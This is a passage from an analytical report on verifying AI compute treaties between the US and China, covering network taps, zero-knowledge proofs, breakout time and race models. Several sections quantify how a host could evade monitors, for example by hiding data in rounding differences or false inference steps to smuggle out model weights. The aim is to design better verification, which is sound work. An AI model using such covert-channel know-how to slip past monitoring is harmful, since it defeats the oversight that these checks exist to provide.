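The host may worry that the monitors' recording device sends them more than hashes. A passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the host a copy of everything the device sends. The host can recalculate the hashes and look for anything extra, but it can't use the splitter to interfere with what the monitors receive. Both sides can inspect the splitter much more easily than a chip because it contains no logic.

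Random numbers raise a similar problem, because network traffic needs some of them for security and whoever chooses them could use them to pass a message. Each side therefore commits to a secret number before either reveals its own, and a device combines the two. Neither side can control the result unless they collude.

The monitors can get strong evidence from few checks. If the host has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed doesn't rise with the size of the data centre, so monitors can check a smaller share of a large site's records for the same confidence.

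If the monitors own the machines that do the recomputing, they can read the program and confirm that it is an approved model, but the host has to worry about leaks. If the host owns them, its secrets are safer, but the monitors can check only outward features, such as how much data went in and how much computing produced each answer. Training on a trillion words or parts of words takes about a million times as much input as even a very long question, so limits on input size might be enough to rule out training. Researchers have proposed a rule of this kind, but specialists have yet to test it thoroughly.

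*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a compromise in which several different machines inside the host's facility repeat the work and check one another's results. The host's confidential data never leaves the facility, even in encrypted form.

An outside assessment of Plan A, published in July 2026, examined a hypothetical leak of 1,000 bits a second from the monitors' machines. A model of a trillion bytes contains 8 trillion bits, so copying it at that rate would take 8 billion seconds, or about 250 years. If a thief first compressed the model 16-fold, copying it would still take about 16 years.

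Short secrets are much harder to protect. A two-page description of a better training method might take up 5,000 bytes, which would leak in 40 seconds at the same rate. A customer's message could leak even faster. A host whose lead rests on a few ideas therefore has much more to fear from recomputation than one whose main secret is the finished model.

MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* accepts leaks of a few thousand bits a second because tolerating them makes the defences vastly cheaper. Those rates are too slow to be useful for ordinary large-scale training. Copying even a fairly small model, with 70 billion parameters, would take over three years at 5,000 bits a second, so the standard is reasonable for protecting models, though not for protecting ideas.

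A different leak would help the host cheat. AI chips round their calculations, so the result can depend slightly on the order in which they add numbers. If the monitors excuse every small difference between the original answer and the repeat, the host can hide information in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits could escape with each token, the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step. A data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then send out 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a trillion-byte model in under three days.

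The estimate is for the worst case, in which the data centre is fully busy and the host controls every answer. The remedy is to make the calculations exactly repeatable. If the host records details such as how it grouped customers' requests, other machines can repeat the arithmetic in the same order. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that does this for a leading model, reportedly with little loss of speed. If exact repetition becomes normal, most of this hiding place disappears.

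Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their recording device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They have run a software simulation, and other engineers have built early versions of network taps, but nobody has tested the complete system against a determined opponent. The device records only traffic on connections to the outside world, so it doesn't directly prevent secret work inside, but it makes the results hard to get out. According to Cankaya, copying the much faster traffic between chips raises open engineering questions.

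### Proving an answer without showing the work

Zero-knowledge proofs would let the monitors check the work without putting the host's data on their own machines. In a standard illustration, the host wants to prove that two balls, one red and one green, are different colours to a colour-blind inspector who sees them as identical. She holds them behind her back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again, and the host says whether she swapped them. Someone who couldn't tell the balls apart would have to guess, and would get 20 answers right in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers the inspector can be almost certain the balls differ, but she still doesn't know which is red.

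For a data centre, the host replaces this conversation with a mathematical proof:

1. The host gives the monitors a hash of the approved model.
2. It also gives them hashes of the questions and answers, as it does for recomputation.
3. The monitors choose an answer at random.
4. The host calculates a proof that the approved model produced this answer from the recorded question.
5. The monitors check the proof on their own computer, without seeing the model.

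Standard proof systems conceal a model's parameters but reveal its layout, such as the number of layers, which may itself be a trade secret. Some researchers have hidden the layout too, though for simpler image-recognition models.

The usual objection is that such methods take too much computing. Ammann and Dalrymple's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls them "egregiously expensive" for AI. The July 2026 assessment found that, in experiments with very small models, proving one output took over a million times as much computing as producing it. But it questioned the objection, because the host has to prove only a random sample of outputs.

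Suppose a proof costs c times as much as the original calculation, and the host sets aside a share s of its computing for proofs. It can then prove a fraction s/c of its outputs. With c at a million and s at 0.1%, this is

0.001 / 1,000,000 = 1 / 1,000,000,000,

or one output in a billion. A cheat could therefore expect to fake about a billion outputs before the monitors picked one it couldn't prove. This sounds like a lot, but the 200,000-chip data centre produces 400 million tokens a second. If all of them were false, the monitors would on average need only 2.5 seconds' worth of output to find one. If one in a million were false, they would need about a month's worth.

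The author first concluded that only a few gigabytes could escape this way, because a token takes up only a few bytes. In a later correction, the author pointed out that each inference step also produces internal notes on the text so far, perhaps 30,000 bytes of them. A false step could hide information in these notes as well as in the token, so a billion false steps could carry about 30 terabytes.

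| Cost of a proof, relative to the original | Share of computing used for proofs | Average number of false steps before a check | Data they could carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 times | 0.1% | 1 billion | 30 terabytes |
| 1,000,000 times | 1% | 100 million | 3 terabytes |
| 10,000 times | 0.1% | 10 million | 300 gigabytes |
| 10,000 times | 1% | 1 million | 30 gigabytes |

The author still thought that 30 terabytes "doesn't seem too bad". That seems too relaxed when the aim is to keep the results of secret training from leaving, since 30 terabytes could hold thirty models of a trillion bytes each. The argument for sampling still holds after the correction, because proofs that need less computing, or a larger share of computing devoted to them, would reduce that amount.

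One of Plan A's designers replied that the team had overlooked random sampling and imagined proving every token. The designer had also heard from specialists that each proof must cover all the text that came before, which could multiply the computation needed by another 10,000. The assessment's author answered that this shouldn't be necessary if the host also supplies hashes of the internal notes. They have not settled the question. If the specialists are right, the figure of one output in a billion would become one in 10 trillion.

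*A system overview* gives a more encouraging calculation for a model with 13 billion parameters. A published proof system needed about 803 seconds on one chip to prove one pass through the model. If a data centre of 200,000 chips used 100 of them for this, it could complete about 11,000 proofs a day. A day without a failed proof would show, with 95% confidence, that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. The largest models would take more computing time to check, though the paper predicts that this time will grow more slowly than model size.

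Mistakes in the proof system are another danger. Engineers must translate the model's calculation into equations, and if they leave out a necessary equation, the host may be able to prove something false. This has happened in other uses of these proofs. zkSecurity's *Comparison of formal verification frameworks for arithmetic circuits* examines tools for showing mathematically that such translations are correct.

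### How strong the checks would have to be

The most useful sceptical assessment is *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, which concludes that current prototypes would probably be ineffective, mainly because of reinforcement learning. With today's training methods, any one of three improvements would probably be enough:

- The monitors account for more than 95% of the data centre's computing or memory.
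- They wipe memory every few minutes.
- They recompute answers so exactly that the host can hide information in less than 0.01% of the traffic.

Amodo Design's 43 minutes is roughly ten times too long for the second, even without disks. Cankaya and colleagues estimate a leak of about 0.5% of the most a token could carry, which is 50 times too large for the third. Exactly repeatable software might close that gap.

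The essay's author at first doubted that governments could have any of these measures ready at short notice, but became more hopeful after further discussions. The author then thought that accounting for memory and more exact recomputation were probably workable, and expected some prototypes within months. Any of the measures might then delay a cheat by at least a year. But AI systems that quickly invent new training methods might find some that need so little communication that the checks no longer work.

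### Machine-written proofs of software

AI may also make the monitoring equipment more trustworthy. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input the specification covers. It has been too slow for most software. Proving that seL4, the small core of an operating system, was correct took 20 person-years.

In a plan for a British government research programme, Ammann (2026) argues that AI now writes software much faster than people can verify it. The programme aims to use AI to expand formal verification far beyond what is possible today.

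*A system overview* partly connects formal verification to treaties by advising each side never to trust software from abroad unless someone can formally verify it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* also uses formal methods to verify the rules for moving data between sealed parts of a data centre. We can infer fairly safely that machine-written proofs would make such equipment quicker to build, because the programs that calculate hashes or compare answers are small and have clear specifications.

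It wouldn't matter much if an American company's AI wrote the proofs, because Chinese engineers could write their own small program to check them line by line. Washington and Beijing would still have to agree on the specification, since a valid proof is useless if it proves the wrong property.

Proofs about software also can't guarantee that a chip runs the verified program faithfully, because the manufacturer could have altered the chip. Cankaya and colleagues cite research finding that no single inspection method gives enough assurance against a highly capable state. Machine-written proofs therefore seem most useful for small devices that each side builds for itself, with the other side checking what comes out.

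### Discoveries in cryptography

AI could also weaken the mathematics behind some of these methods. Zero-knowledge proofs usually rely on problems believed to be too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. Some proof systems rely on problems involving hashes, others on elliptic curves, and a newer group on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

The implications for AI treaties are again an inference, but if an AI system found a new attack on certain lattice problems, it would threaten at most the proof systems that rely on similar problems, not those built on hashes. Proofs based on elliptic curves are already known to be vulnerable to a large quantum computer. Negotiators would have no reason to abandon zero-knowledge proofs altogether after such a discovery, but the possibility of one is a good reason not to depend on a single mathematical assumption.

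Secret discoveries would be more dangerous than published ones. If one government's AI found a way to forge proofs of compliance and the government kept it secret, it could train whatever it liked while its rival went on accepting the proofs. Governments have kept major cryptographic discoveries secret before. Researchers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, several years before academics published the idea, and the agency did not disclose their work until 1997.

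Negotiators could reduce this risk by requiring two kinds of proof that depend on different mathematical problems, so that a cheater would have to break both. They could also require the host to keep its original data for several years. If someone later exposed a flaw in the proofs, the monitors could choose old records and have a sealed cluster recompute them. This check would still depend on sound hashes, because a host that could find different data with the same hash could substitute it for the original.

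## Whether a violation would be caught in time and answered

Discovering a hidden cluster, or a host that fails to prove what its chips were doing, protects the agreement only if the other side still has time to respond and does so. Daley points out that if monitors detect a forbidden training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, they learn of the violation too late to prevent it.

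### Time to spare

Breakout time, which a cheat needs to gain an irreversible advantage, has to leave room for two delays. Detection time runs from the start of cheating until the monitors have evidence. Response time runs from then until countermeasures take effect, so it includes checking the evidence, arguing about it and acting on it. The time left over is

useful warning = breakout time − detection time − response time.

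If breakout takes 12 months, detection six and the response three, the injured side has three months to spare. If breakout takes only six months, the response takes effect three months too late, even though detection and response are as fast as before.

Detection time depends on luck. Suppose monitors have an independent 10% chance each month of noticing a covert project, and a response takes three months. If breakout takes 12 months, they have nine months to notice the project and a 61% chance of doing so. If breakout takes six months, they have three months and a 27% chance. The p in the deterrence formula should therefore be the chance of detecting a violation in time to respond, which can be low even if the monitors would eventually catch nearly every cheat.

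How long breakout takes depends on how a country cheats. A covert project with a tiny share of the world's chips might need years, which gives monitors many chances to detect it. Secret training on declared chips could finish in days, so a monthly inspection would probably come too late. For this reason, Daley wants monitoring to continue during training.

A government could also break out openly by expelling the inspectors and using all its declared data centres for whatever it liked. Everyone would know within a day, but the government would have far more computing power than any covert project, and only a fast response could stop it. This is one reason Plan A lets each country destroy the other's new data centres.

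### Why breakout time may be shrinking

METR measures AI progress by how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) found that this task length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was now doubling about every 3.6 months, on tasks that mostly involve software.

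If a decisive lead takes a fixed number of doublings, breakout time shrinks in proportion to the doubling time. Twelve months would become 12 × 3.6/7, or about six months, as in the example above.

The measurement seems solid enough for this purpose. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A 10% error would put breakout time between about 5.6 and 6.8 months, still well short of the nine months that detection and response take together.

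*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that another METR investigation found capabilities inside Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the increase. Even a 1.3-fold speedup would use up nearly all the spare time in the example.

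| Speed of AI progress | Breakout time | After six months for detection and three for response |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 12 months | 3 months to spare |
| 1.3 times faster | 9.2 months | About a week to spare |
| 2 times faster | 6 months | 3 months too late |
| 3 times faster | 4 months | 5 months too late |

The time available to catch and answer a violation could shrink further. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

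These figures describe leading companies with enormous data centres, so they apply best to a country that breaks out openly. A covert project could use AI researchers too, but they would compete with its experiments for time on its few chips. The figures also describe a world without an agreement. If a treaty slowed the declared projects, a cheat would have fewer new methods to copy. And nobody knows whether a decisive lead takes one doubling or ten. So the evidence gives good reason to expect shorter breakout times, but it isn't enough to estimate how short they would be.

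### Whether AI can speed up the monitors

AI can speed up parts of detection. Software can examine a satellite image as soon as it arrives, or compare a year of electricity records in an afternoon. But it can't make the satellite pass over sooner or find a building before construction starts.

Responding to a violation involves more judgement, which AI is weaker at. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether a strange power bill is an accounting error or a sign of a secret programme seems closer to these tasks than to writing code, which a computer can check automatically. Governments also have to consult allies and pass sanctions,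 which take time to hurt the violator.

The combination matters because a slow response uses up a larger share of a shorter breakout time.

| Breakout time | Chance of noticing each month | Response time | Chance of noticing in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10% | 3 months | 61% |
| 6 months | 10% | 3 months | 27% |
| 6 months | 20% | 3 months | 49% |
| 6 months | 10% | 1.5 months | 38% |
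| 6 months | 20% | 1.5 months | 63% |

When breakout time halves, doubling the monitors' chance of noticing a violation each month doesn't quite make up for it, because governments would also have to respond twice as fast. A treaty could speed up their response by settling the penalties in advance. If monitors are already quick and governments are slow, this would save more time than better software for sorting images.

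### Three inspections or seven

Governments have to agree on how much doubt they will accept before they can respond to a suspected violation. In the 1963 test-ban talks, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so a compromise on five might not have saved the comprehensive ban.

Suppose seismographs record 100 tremors a year that might be tests, and ten of them are. If inspectors choose tremors at random, three visits give them a 27% chance of catching at least one test, and seven give them a 53% chance. If the gain from cheating is modest and a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter it, three visits would do. If the gain is larger and deterrence takes a 50% chance, the inspectors would need seven. A seismologist could calculate the chances of detection, but would have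 no special knowledge of how much Moscow stood to gain from a secret test or how severely Washington would punish one.

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher makes a broader version of this argument in her history of nuclear verification. As Daley summarises it, technical evidence limits the range of plausible answers. Instruments miss events below a certain size, evasion costs money, and false alarms occur at a measurable rate. But politicians decide how much of the remaining risk is tolerable, so "adequate" verification is a political judgement.

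Both sides of a treaty debate can also exploit uncertainty about whether cheating would be detected. Opponents of the nuclear test ban assumed the conditions that made it easiest to muffle an explosion in an underground cavity, and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the treaty. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to hide a test this way and what would happen to a country caught trying. Both sides used real science, but it could not establish how much risk of cheating was acceptable.

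The amount of inspection governments will tolerate can change a great deal. Under the 1987 missile treaty, the same two rivals accepted up to 20 inspections a year and let each other's monitors stay permanently outside missile factories. Those inspections covered different weapons, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the increase was much larger than the gap between three and seven inspections, and better instruments explain only part of it.

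An AI treaty would raise the same kind of dispute. The parties would have to decide the size of the smallest secret training run that monitors must be able to find, and how reliably and quickly they must find it. Daley expects some technical objections to expose real defects and others to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". Either kind could contribute to the loop he describes, in which doubt and demands for access increase each other.

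Under the useful-warning formula, if breakout takes six months and a response takes three, monitoring that needs four months is inadequate however certain its results are. A government could reasonably accept weaker evidence that arrives in two months, provided its first response is mild, such as a request to inspect. Demanding near-certainty can therefore make an agreement less safe, because reaching it uses up time needed for the response.

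### Why a government that knows may say nothing

Suppose American intelligence learns of a hidden Chinese data centre by tapping a phone at a power company. If Washington publishes the recording, Beijing can find the tap, and Washington loses the source. If Washington keeps the recording secret, its allies have to take its word for the violation when they decide whether to join sanctions. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this the disclosure dilemma. States often want to reveal that another state is breaking the rules, but hold back because the evidence would also reveal how they got it.

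Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organisation can help if it receives intelligence and keeps it confidential. They found that governments shared more intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency after it became better at protecting secrets, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. This is encouraging, though many other things affect how many countries pursue a bomb.

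The remedy would be harder to copy for AI. Daley imagines a technical secretariat that the United States and China would govern together. Both governments would be reluctant to give such a body the name of an agent inside the other's secret project. The remedy might work better for evidence that is sensitive but replaceable, such as a satellite image with some detail removed.

A government that stays silent in public can still complain privately, and it might prefer to do so anyway if it wants to keep the treaty. But protecting a source usually slows the response, because officials have to look for other evidence they can show. It can also weaken deterrence, because a cheating state that expects its rival to stay quiet has less to fear from detection.

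Commercial satellites have changed who makes this choice. In 2021, after researchers at the Federation of American Scientists published images of China's new missile silos, US Strategic Command all but confirmed the discovery on Twitter. The political scientists Theo Milonopoulos and Erik Lin-Greenberg, writing for Good Authority, think Strategic Command had probably known about the silos for a long time. They suggest Washington may have kept quiet to protect its sources, or to avoid public pressure for a harder line on Beijing. Once the researchers had published, Strategic Command could confirm the story without revealing what its own satellites could see.

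China had broken no treaty by building the silos, so the case is evidence about disclosure, not punishment. It suggests that commercial images could speed up a response, because officials can show them to allies at once. But leaders also lose the chance to think in private. In 1962 the Kennedy administration was able to keep the early days of the Cuban missile crisis secret during an election campaign, partly because the government controlled the photographs. Today a think tank might publish such photographs first. Public opinion could then push leaders towards confrontation, a worry raised in a Good Authority article.

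An image can also leave the other side's motive unclear. Some analysts speculated that China wanted outsiders to find the silos, as part of a shell game to hide how many missiles it had. An image of a suspected AI site would be even more ambiguous, because an undeclared building with large cooling towers might house a forbidden project, belong to a careless company, or contain something other than AI chips. A researcher who published a mistaken accusation could start a crisis that an intelligence agency would have avoided by checking first.

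### Explaining the evidence away

Even when good evidence is public, leaders may decide that it doesn't mean what it seems to mean. A critic of Plan A argues that this is the plan's weakest point. Its instruments all produce evidence that someone has to interpret, for example by deciding whether a gap in the chip count is a clerical mistake or a secret project.

The plan's own discussion of how it might fail supports the critic. In several of those scenarios, the monitoring works but people cause the failure: regulators defer to the companies they oversee, officials underestimate risks because they want their own programme to succeed, or a leader decides it is time to race ahead and dares the world to stop him.

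Plan A relies here more on the threat to destroy each side's data centres than on good character. The critic accepts this for violations that everyone can count, but replies that incentives can't stop people from interpreting ambiguous evidence to suit themselves. That seems right. The threat may even make the problem worse, because leaders have a strong reason not to find a violation if finding one would force them to start a dangerous confrontation.

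As a remedy, the critic proposes a public standard of conduct that commits leaders to telling the truth and repairing the harm they cause. This would probably achieve little by itself, because a leader who can explain away a hidden data centre can also explain away breaking a promise to be honest.

Agreeing on the consequences in advance looks more promising. Daley calls for a rapid way to challenge suspicious activity and for graduated penalties, such as closer inspection or the suspension of market access. The procedure might work like this:

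1. Any alarm above an agreed level automatically gives the other side the right to inspect within a week.
2. If the host allows the visit and the inspectors find nothing, the matter ends there.
3. If the host refuses, the refusal is itself a violation, and trade penalties begin two weeks later.
4. Leaders have to decide only on anything more serious.

The early steps have to be mild because many alarms will be false. But they replace an ambiguous question about a power bill with a simpler one about whether the host let inspectors in. Leaders could still cancel the penalties, but they would have to do so openly, which is harder than ignoring a worrying report. The procedure would not help much against a government that had already decided to leave the agreement.

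Plan A's open research is also a partial answer, because one country's officials can't decide alone what a public record means. It protects better against a regulator who goes easy on a domestic company than against two governments that both find it convenient to ignore a violation.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, the two leaders agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They did not sign a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree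 to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

The two sides use different names for the talks. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes official statements in which the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference may be harmless, but a treaty would need a shared definition of whatever it limited.

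EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that on November 10 Bessent set out the subjects the United States wanted to discuss, which were how to assess advanced models before release, keep humans in control and send rapid warnings. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that China's public summary had not listed these subjects. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they had to report or what should happen after an alert. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

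On November 16, the United States tightened restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that AI should have "minimum guardrails", but Trump said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also quotes him as saying the same day that he opposed strong regulations to control and suppress the technology. On November 20, Bessent announced the commitment on military decisions.

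| Step | What is public | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | First round in September, another due in November | None |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September; no public rules on what to report | None; each government reports its own incidents |
| Military crisis communications | Memorandum planned in September | None |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Agreed in November without a definition | None announced |
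| Humans in military AI decisions | Announced in November | None announced |

None of these steps gives either government a new way to check what the other is doing. The incident channel comes closest, but it relies on each side to report its own accidents, and a government that was cheating would not report the cheating. The channel could still shorten response time, because officials who already know whom to call can ask about a suspicious building the same day. They can also ask in private, which helps a government that doesn't want to reveal its sources.

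Researchers from both countries have gone further than their governments. On November 24, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by twelve American, Chinese and other experts. It commits neither government to anything, but it examines how to turn broad aims for AI into specific, checkable claims and discusses three complementary approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Inspections, zero-knowledge proofs and network taps would be natural examples. Shih and colleagues say the methods vary in maturity and that finding ones both countries can accept will take more research, testing and contact with the authorities.

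An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring system. Daley takes this as evidence that joint testing can come before political agreement, but he thinks there isn't time for a 20-year programme on AI. He proposes short rounds of testing that specialists could begin unofficially. These would measure how quickly each monitoring system gives a warning, as well as what it can detect and what information it leaks.

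## Whether knowing more about a rival slows a race or speeds it up

Rivals without an agreement still watch each other, and what they learn affects how fast they develop a technology and how much care they take. A government may slow down if it finds its rival far behind, but it may start skipping safety tests if it finds that the two are level.

### A race in which ignorance is safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

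Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.25, with e = 1 and µ = 2. If each knows only its own capability, the best strategy in the model is to set safety at half of that capability. The stronger team wins with a safety of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%.

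If both teams know both capabilities, they know the leader is ahead by only 0.25. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.25, the follower could overtake it by cutting its own precautions further, and would do so because it gains nothing from the leader's success. The leader therefore cuts its safety level to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises to 75%.

If the follower's capability were only 0.5, the same knowledge would help. The leader would be a full point ahead and could afford complete safety, whereas in ignorance it would still have run a 25% risk. Knowledge makes a lopsided race safer and a close one more dangerous, so the overall effect depends on how often races are close. For two teams, the formulas give these average chances of disaster:

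| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams are safest when they don't even know their own capability, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Governments can't choose to be that ignorant. Monitoring would move them from the fourth column to the fifth. That move nearly triples the danger in the third row but reduces it in the last, where the teams are less hostile.

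The difference is large in the third row because disasters have different causes in the two situations. When capabilities are secret, only weak teams take risks, so a disaster requires both teams to be weak. When capabilities are known, a disaster only requires the teams to be close in capability.

### How much luck there is in a race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed one assumption and got a different answer. In their model the team with the higher score only has a better chance of winning. If the two scores are k₁ and k₂, the first team wins with probability

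1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.25 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 2, 82% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns back into the older one.

In the main example, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when m is above about 6. As m falls, luck matters more, so a team that drops a precaution improves its chance of winning only a little but still adds to the risk of disaster. Two evenly matched teams that know they are close therefore become much more careful, while teams that don't know each other's capabilities adjust more slowly.

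At the example's enmity of 0.9 and µ of 1.44, the older formulas give a risk of about 49% with or without openness, so openness hardly matters even in a perfectly decisive race. Openness does serious harm only when the race is decisive and capabilities vary widely.

Decisiveness here means how reliably a lead turns into victory, not how much the winner gains, though AI could be decisive in both senses. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness (m) to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one, because developers then know what their effort will produce. Much AI progress fits that description because it has come from adding compute. An unexpected new algorithm would make the outcome depend more on luck.

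Both models also start by assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster. That is doubtful for AI, since several companies train dangerous models at once. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax the assumption and find that teams become less careful, because each is only partly responsible for the outcome. With e = 1, µ = 2 and a perfectly decisive race, if the loser's carelessness matters as much as the winner's, the risk when teams know nothing rises from zero to 50%.

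Neither model lets the teams sign an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues mention that coordination could take teams out of the race to the bottom, but they don't model it. Their result is therefore a warning about exposing capabilities when no deal is available, and it doesn't show that monitoring would harm a deal.

### Information that helps cheats

Economists have a more encouraging result for rivals who deal with each other year after year. Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, proved that clearer public signals widen the range of outcomes that players can sustain. One signal is clearer than another if adding noise to the first would produce the second.

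Suppose an agreement is worth 10 a year to each of two states, they value each year's gain at 90% of the previous year's, and they abandon the agreement for good at the first alarm. With no false alarms, the agreement is worth a total of 100 to each state. A 10% chance of a false alarm each year reduces that to about 53, while a 1% chance reduces it only to about 92.

Cartels, in which companies secretly agree to keep prices high, seem to need good monitoring for the same reason, yet some have worked to limit what their members know. In *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) showed that this can be profitable, because better information also helps a member find a more profitable way to cheat.

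*The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, by Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, describes a real cartel that rigged bids for contracts. Whenever it was worried about cheating, it kept the winning bid secret from the members who had agreed to lose. Suppose a job costs 80 and the chosen winner will bid 100. A member who knows this can bid 99, take the job and make 19. If the winner instead secretly picks 90 or 100 at random, a bid of 99 succeeds only half the time and earns 9.5 on average. A bid of 89 always succeeds but earns 9. Secrecy therefore halves the most a cheater can expect to make, but it also lowers the cartel's average price.

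The two results are consistent because they concern different kinds of information. Kandori's signals show everyone what the players have done, which makes cheating easier to detect. With the cartel's secret, members would have known how to cheat, which would have raised the gain from cheating (G in the deterrence formula). For an AI agreement, a report that an American laboratory stayed under the limit last month is like Kandori's signals. A report on how close the laboratory is to automating its research is closer to the cartel's secret, because Beijing could use it to judge when a secret sprint would gain it the most.

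Sugaya and Wolitzky do not claim that privacy is always better, and MIT News (2018) reports that transparency does more to help a cartel when business conditions are volatile. AI development is volatile, so rivals might need to share some information about capabilities to keep their limits sensible.

A go-between could hold this information and release only part of it. In *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026), an algorithm that can see market conditions raises a cartel's profits by choosing what to tell the companies. The joint secretariat that Daley imagines could similarly examine detailed training records and tell the two governments only whether each had complied. But someone would have to decide what the secretariat should do if the records showed that one side was about to make a breakthrough.

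### The German bomb and the missile gap

During the Second World War, American scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. This fear helped drive the Manhattan Project, which by 1944 was taking 0.4% of US economic output. Albert Einstein, who had urged the US government to act, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

Better information about Germany's bomb program might well have prevented the Manhattan Project if it had come early enough, but it came too late to change much. In late 1944, American investigators found German papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost all his colleagues carried on.

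The missile gap of the late 1950s was another false alarm, and this time the rival encouraged it. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues think he hoped to persuade Washington that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, and the United States responded by building its own as fast as it could. In 1961 the United States had 40 of these missiles to the Soviet Union's four.

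Satellites helped expose the mistake. The first successful American reconnaissance satellite returned its film in August 1960, and in September 1961 US intelligence sharply cut its estimate of the Soviet force. But by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles, about 25 times as many as when it learned it was ahead. Factories, budgets and military plans were already in place, and they continued after the fear that had prompted them was gone.

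The Soviet response was more worrying. In October 1961, Washington announced that it was far ahead. The following year Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for the gap the Americans had exposed. He also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion, but the case still counts against the models' prediction that a rival that knows it is far behind will take fewer risks.

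Emery-Xu and colleagues use other cases that suit their theory better. The Soviet Union openly launched its first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, when it and the United States were close in the space race. The United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite less than four months later. South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979, and no rival raced to match it. These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, because the researchers chose them to show how it works.

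Satellites became more useful once the superpowers wanted limits, as in SALT I. But that agreement came nearly 12 years after the first satellite pictures, so accurate information did not slow this race until the governments had another reason to slow down.

### Monitoring that guides an attack

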